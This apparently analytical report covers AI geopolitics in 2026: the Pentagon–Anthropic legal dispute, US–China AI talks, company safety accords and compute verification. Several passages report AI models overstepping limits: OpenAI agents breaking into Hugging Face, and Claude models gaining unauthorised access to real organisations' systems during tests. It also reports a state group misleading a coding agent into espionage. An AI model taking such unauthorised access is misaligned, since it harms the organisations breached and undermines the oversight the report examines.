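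Much of this technology has both civilian and military uses, and Bego argues that defence spending on it could help middle powers catch up with the United States and China. An army can be a dependable first customer for a start-up that would otherwise move to America to find investors. Engineers hired for this work may later found civilian companies nearby. Fighting a war also gives a country expertise that it could not get through spending alone. Ukrainian drones have reportedly outperformed Western ones, and Gulf states and the US military have asked Ukrainian specialists for help against Iranian drones. Israel has the world's 29th-largest economy but ranks seventh in one index of national AI industries.

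Venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, but American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of Europe's NATO members combined. At that ratio, the absolute gap can widen even if European investment grows faster. For example, if American investment grew by 40% from 3 units and European investment grew by 80% from 1 unit, the gap would widen from 2 units to 2.4.

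Israel and South Korea, two of Bego's main examples, have also lived with the threat of war for decades, and other countries could not quickly copy the close ties between their armies and technology companies. Ukraine's experience with drones does not help it make advanced chips. Bego leaves artificial general intelligence out of the analysis, so the argument suits a world in which cheap AI is good enough. Defence spending seems more likely to produce new suppliers of applications than to remove the chokepoints in chips.

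The paper also warns that AI development could become more fragmented and more closely tied to national security. The US government already justifies its export controls partly by pointing out that the Chinese government can call on any Chinese company to help its army. As American and European developers take on more military work, foreign customers may come to see them the same way and buy from domestic suppliers instead. Over time, countries could end up with incompatible systems. Bego advises companies to design infrastructure that they can copy from one jurisdiction to another, and to make their regional operations legally separable. That would protect a company from a sudden break between governments, but governments would also have less to lose from such a break.

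### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, the terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

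In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

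Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

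The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied one of the laws. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban, which the court thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

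On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude the Pentagon already runs, but it shapes each new version in training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority held that good intentions made no difference because the law concerns what a supplier might do to a product, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions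 the government dislikes.

The two rulings are partly compatible because the appeals court applied a broader definition of risk. But they disagree about why the government acted. The California court found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals majority found that it was responding to the rejected contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

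### Who depended on whom?

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's own business. Its main agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 0.3% of the $65 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski say it raised in a single funding round in May 2026. The ban on defence contractors was a much bigger threat, because many of them also buy AI for civilian work. Anthropic told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Yet it raised the $65 billion two months after the designation, so investors evidently did not expect the ban to ruin it.

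The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. Hegseth had said that many other vendors would accept his terms, but the department still allowed itself as long as 180 days to remove Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. A military that has built a model into classified systems and its contractors' products cannot replace it quickly, even though models may be the easiest layer of the AI stack to swap.

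One of Hegseth's deputies also worried that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Bot Mutiny says this worry followed an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and has said publicly that it never objected to particular operations.

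The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use lawful tools. A commander also needs to know that a system will be available in the next operation. These are reasons to choose another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could just not buy the model. Punishing the company's other business goes further than refusing to buy, because it puts pressure on every supplier that might want similar limits.

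Henderson's dissent warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If so, outsiders would learn less about the limits that suppliers ask for and the military rejects.

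The incentives are like those in the race models. If only one company insists on a limit, it can lose its military business to a rival, but if every supplier insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have nobody to switch to. Some employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have seen a common interest, since they filed a brief in a personal capacity to support Anthropic, but their employers still compete for the contracts.

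Allied armies are in a weaker position than the Pentagon. An ally that uses an American model must accept the supplier's terms and keep the US government's permission, and it has little power to punish either one.

### Data centres as military targets

Rebuilding a destroyed data centre takes much longer than lifting an export order, which a government can do in a day. Clancy and Naugle compare AI capacity to air power, which depends on airfields that an enemy can find and bomb. Iran's March strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE fit that comparison.

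Cloud customers can protect themselves by keeping copies of their data and software in another region. Laws that require data to stay in the country make this harder, particularly in a small country where the same drones can reach every site. A hospital that keeps all its records in its own country to protect them from foreign courts may therefore be more exposed to a foreign attack. Governments could ease this trade-off by letting essential services keep encrypted copies in an allied country.

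Very large sites concentrate the risk. The five-gigawatt campus planned in the UAE could power about 3.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 8% of the estimated world total of 44 million H100 equivalents. A company could answer users' requests from many smaller sites, but it could hardly spread the training of a large model in the same way.

Insurance can pay for a new building but cannot restore the lost computing time. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so operators in the Gulf have to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves. This cost offsets some of the region's advantage in cheap energy. It matters less to a government that wants a domestic data centre for security reasons than to a company that could build in Texas instead.

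### Frontier models and cyber defence

Security agencies also want access to frontier models because attackers already use them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group presented the work to the model as defensive security testing, then left it to do 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the model's reports because some of the results were made up.

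Models have since become better at this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt, though none could finish it. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress. In the July tests of Kimi K3, the strongest American models, with their safeguards off, finished a different simulated attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. That attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours.

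Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025, a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI in security saved over $2 million per breach on average. Part of that saving probably has other causes, since organisations that can afford these tools are also likely to have more skilled staff.

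If a supplier's government withdrew a model, as Washington did in June, a foreign cyber agency could lose its best tool while its attackers kept theirs. But that danger is rarely the most urgent problem. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still result from basic failings, and that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

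Suppose a ministry suffers 100 intrusions a year, 80 through known weaknesses and 20 through unreported flaws. Better maintenance that halves the first group would prevent 40 intrusions, while a frontier model that halves the second would prevent 10. The model might also help with maintenance, but only if the ministry installs the fixes.

### A request to pause cryptography research

Intelligence agencies can use a new way to break encryption to spy, but everyone who relies on that encryption also needs to know it is vulnerable. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told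 the government about weaknesses they had found.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause.

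The NSA both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems, and a pause before disclosing a weakness in a cryptographic method could serve either purpose. It gives engineers time to replace the method before criminals learn about the weakness, but it also gives the agency time to exploit the weakness abroad. A bank in Shanghai that used the same method would need the warning as much as one in New York, but rivalry gives the American and Chinese governments a reason to keep such discoveries from each other.

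The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Experience from the 1990s supports this view. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. This history shows that secrecy tends to fail over years, but it is weaker evidence against a delay of a few months, which might be long enough to repair the most important systems.

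### More reliable, or rushed?

Armed forces sometimes demand stricter checks than ordinary customers do. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before letting it support Top Secret projects. In June 2025, Claude received the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified government work. But these checks mainly concern spies, leaks and intruders, and do not establish whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer. A department can therefore keep its security standards and still deploy a system that makes too many mistakes.

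The Pentagon's January order loosened a different kind of check by taking away a supplier's right to exclude uses for which the supplier's own tests had found its model unsuitable. The order appeared in a memo section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Little may change if officials still run demanding tests of their own before each use, but nobody else has the authority to require those tests.

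The government version of Claude already had weaker safeguards than the commercial one. Its monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. These differences have sensible reasons, since the commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and an intelligence agency cannot send secret material to a company for review. But Anthropic learns less from failures in military use than it would from the same failures in an office.

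Ukraine provides the best evidence that military demand can quickly make a system more reliable. A pilot knows at once when a drone loses its target, and the developer can try a fix within days. Bego notes that AI in these drones mostly assists human pilots, so their use is not evidence that fully autonomous weapons work well.

That feedback is much weaker in intelligence work. Someone a model wrongly flags as a threat may never find out, and an analyst who trusts the model may not look for the error. Bego warns that as governments and technology companies come to rely on each other, both could feel pressured into "removing safeguards and rushing potentially harmful deployment". That risk is greatest for systems such as intelligence tools, whose mistakes are hard to see. Keeping humans involved in military AI decisions, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to do in November, helps only if those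 people have the time and information to catch mistakes.

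## What happened to shared safeguards

Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI came out of their third meeting of 2026, in Shenzhen on 19 November. They had already met in Beijing in May and in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Treasury Secretary Bessent pointed out in a speech that presidents of the two countries had never met so often in one year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

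### Three summits

The May meeting produced only an agreement to talk. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had held one such meeting in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, but announced no results.

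The first dialogue between the US and China on AI during Trump's presidency took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit soon afterwards, the two governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and American officials had announced the channel before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

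*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The governments differed more in how they explained what they had agreed to.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Covers the risks and benefits of "SI", with another exchange by November | Covers the risks and benefits of "AI", with another exchange in November |
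| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Purpose | Guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings | Prevent misuse, and combine strengths instead of guarding against each other |
| Competition | Trump wants to preserve American leadership | Neither side should seek "unilateral absolute advantage" |

"SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use it, but the Chinese announcement kept the usual term. The last row matters more. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi made his remark about advantage while explaining "fairness", a word both governments use to describe the relationship they want. Trump, by contrast, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United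 States to stay ahead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The incident channel is a political promise by two governments, and outsiders cannot tell whether either is keeping it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

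The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why those details matter. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Even an honest government with a working channel to Beijing would therefore have sent any warning two months late. It might have sent none, because the known victims were American companies and nobody has published a definition of a serious incident.

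A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues call for a "habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. This seems right, because officials who have exchanged minor warnings are more likely to believe a major one.

The November summit added the understanding on military AI. The public account comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day, and AsiaOne quotes two versions from it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link would break the first rule, but it would comply with the second if a human had launched the operation.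 In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither version would be easy to check, because the evidence would be inside classified software. An inspector might establish that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had time to consider the decision.

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Euronews reports that at the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI. Washington had filed its remote-access rule three days before the meeting, but the summit went ahead, so tighter chip controls did not immediately end the safety talks.

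### Safety institutes and the United Nations

Larger groups of countries began making joint statements about AI safety before Trump returned to office. In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration had no binding rules, but several governments set up institutes to test models around that time.

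The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member and set up its own counterpart in 2025.

The network's most useful work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. Their first exercise, on a Meta model, showed that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. Rival governments would face the same problem if they tried to agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities, since they could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed it.

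The institutes have since changed their names and some of their purposes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Its mission includes assessing foreign models and opposing foreign regulation that burdens American companies. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

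The loss of the word "safety" suggests less ambition, but governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what to do about it. British and American testers were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3. But they were allies examining a rival's product, which is much easier than persuading the rival to take part.

China and about 60 other countries signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

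In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can gather and publish evidence, but it cannot enter a laboratory or stop a release.

It published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI incident, on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the brief warns that stopping this incident is no assurance that people could control more capable systems. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Singapore has since proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. In such conventions, governments usually agree on general duties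 first and set firm limits later, as they did for the ozone layer in 1985 and 1987.

Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. The safeguards are therefore starting to divide in the same way as the supply chains. The United States belongs to the main group that tests models together, but China does not. China supported the UN panel, which the United States opposed.

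### What the companies promised

On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page text:

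1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

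The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and to make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

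The third layer could be effective if auditors see enough and can publish what they find. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had this access at Anthropic. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. The evaluators can therefore warn the public, but these arrangements do not allow them to stop a model's release.

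The accord does not limit the pace of capability research, and audits may not make up for that. In Gan's model of three racing labs, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on capability research would lower it far more.

### Clauses for when a rival goes first

Several companies' safety policies let them relax their rules if a competitor behaves recklessly. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

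Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Under its framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of some measures depends on whether other developers adopt them too.

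These clauses are reasonable for a single company, because refusing to release a model does little good if a careless competitor already offers the same abilities. But each company decides for itself when the condition has been met, and one company's use of its clause can trigger another's. If a Chinese developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, one American company may relax its rules in response, and a second may then cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its rules, but requires very little if the rival has no safeguards at all.

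In the best-documented use of this reasoning, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 rather than invoking a clause in it. The company dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. The race models predict this behaviour. It is also evidence that one company's promise is fragile when its competitors have made no matching promise.

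Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026).

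The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed to act together, because American antitrust law does not forbid competitors from independently making the same choice. This distinction complicates cooperation on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see the other doing so, which gives a company that wants mutual restraint good reason to announce its plans. An explicit agreement would be more dependable but much riskier in court.

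Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts consulted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption seems a sensible compromise for shared tests and incident reports, which do not reduce what customers can buy. It would help less with a joint limit on the pace of AI development, which would delay better products, the harm the subscribers complain about.

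### Rivalry, accidents and the order of events

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold AI talks, two months before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, so the dates do not support the idea that a frightening accident brought the rivals together. Fear of what models could do may still have played a part, since two models had made large advances in hacking in April. After the summer's incidents, the two governments added the incident channel and the companies signed their accord.

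The companies' own accidents also did more to bring about the accord than fear of a rival's accidents. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of models exceeding their intended limits during tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records and eventually found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The companies also faced political pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. The published results do not show how many would still favour a slowdown if it meant a smaller lead over China.

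According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators instead thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. This account flatters Beijing, and the timing fits other explanations equally well. But if it is even partly right, rivalry helped start the talks, because the United States had more reason to negotiate with a competitor that was catching up.

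Rivalry seems to have had more effect on what the agreements contain. The two governments promised to talk, warn each other and keep humans involved in military decisions, none of which would make either fall behind in AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." Trump's explanation for avoiding new guardrails supports this reading.

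Competition with China was not the only obstacle to shared safeguards. In Paris, Vance also argued against regulation itself, and the administration might have done so without a Chinese rival. Fear of falling behind also does not easily explain the American vote against the UN panel, because the panel cannot slow anyone down.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns in September while they were ahead. This is the best evidence for people who welcome the competition, because it shows that leaders sometimes give up part of a lead for safety, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies slowed down. There is less evidence that a leading country gets to shape the rules. The United States has used its position mainly to stay out of common rules, while China has been gathering partners for its own.

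The talks could also end quickly. China suspended military and climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over arms sales to the island. The first AI dialogue was held inside trade negotiations, which may have given it senior attention but also exposes it to the next trade dispute. A separate channel between technical staff would be easier for both governments to keep open.

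### The 1987 inspections

Rosenbacke and colleagues answer pessimism about global agreements by recalling that the United States and the Soviet Union once let each other inspect their missile bases. The two countries agreed to these inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles between them.

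Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could visit listed sites at short notice. They also permanently monitored one factory in each country from outside. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned one, so American inspectors measured large shipments as they left and could X-ray some of them. A data centre poses a similar problem, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. The treaty is good evidence that deeply hostile governments can accept intrusive checks when both want the result.

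The comparison fails in several ways. A trained model is a file that a company can copy, unlike a missile, which is a large object that a government owns and can destroy. Barnett (2026, *The Closing Window*) points out that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, so a country could delete its model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, but this point does not depend on that position. Because a country could hide a copy, an agreement would have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it.

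Unlike a ban on missiles with a certain range, a limit on training compute also becomes less effective each year as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, in three years it would take about 3,700 at the lower rate and less than one at the higher rate. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into efficiency, including the techniques that chip shortages have pushed Chinese developers to find.

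The benefits of cheating also differ. Both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could have won a war by hiding a few of the banned missiles. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a country that expects AI to give it overwhelming power and wants to reassure its rivals. The country can stake its reputation on a promise, but losing that reputation may seem trivial once it has that power. A later government may also have different aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible or would last, which is closer to the present situation.

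The missile treaty also had this second weakness. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. But by then the inspections had run their full 13 years, and the treaty had lasted more than 30. An AI agreement could be worth having even if it lasted a much shorter time, provided developers used that time for safety research.

### What inspectors would need to see

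Barnett describes what a verified limit on training would take. Governments would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, check that nobody used them for forbidden training, and track new chips from the factory so that only those data centres received them. They would also restrict some research. Each government would have to prove to the others that it had done this.

Proving that there are no hidden chips would be the hardest part. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of the world's roughly 44 million H100 equivalents, the remaining 0.1% would be 44,000, which is within Barnett's estimate of the 10,000 to 100,000 needed to train a frontier model. By contrast, missing one of the 2,692 missiles would have left one missile. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chips smuggled into China, about 1.1 million H100s, is 25 times the 44,000 missed in this example.

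Military sites would make inspections harder. A government might refuse to let a rival into a classified data centre even if it had nothing to hide there, and the rival would then have to assume the worst. As a last resort, a country could disconnect its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that they had no power, but it would lose all the income from those chips.

Fragmented supply chains would add to inspectors' work. Almost every advanced AI chip now passes through a few factories, so inspectors at those sites could count most new chips before anyone could hide them. Each Chinese plant that becomes able to make AI chips would need its own inspectors, and many of these plants also make ordinary chips. Inspectors would also lose other places to count if memory and chipmaking tools came from separate supply chains. Sovereign AI programmes add data centres in dozens of countries, though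 most of these sites are public and fairly small.

Separate American and Chinese chips would need separate monitoring technology, and each side would have to trust a device that the other might have designed. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians proposed fitting exported chips with location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. As long as Washington uses information about chips to enforce export controls, Beijing will have reason to treat safety monitors as surveillance devices.

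A separate Chinese supply chain could make Beijing more willing to share a register of its chips. If China could make enough good chips itself, the register would be less useful to American officials looking for supplies to cut off. But by then there would be more chips to find, in more places.

Barnett considers a refusal to accept inspection reversible and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. A future president could change the American position on treaties in a day, but nobody could reconstruct the sales history of a million smuggled chips. This is a good argument for keeping reliable records now, before the two governments agree on any limit.
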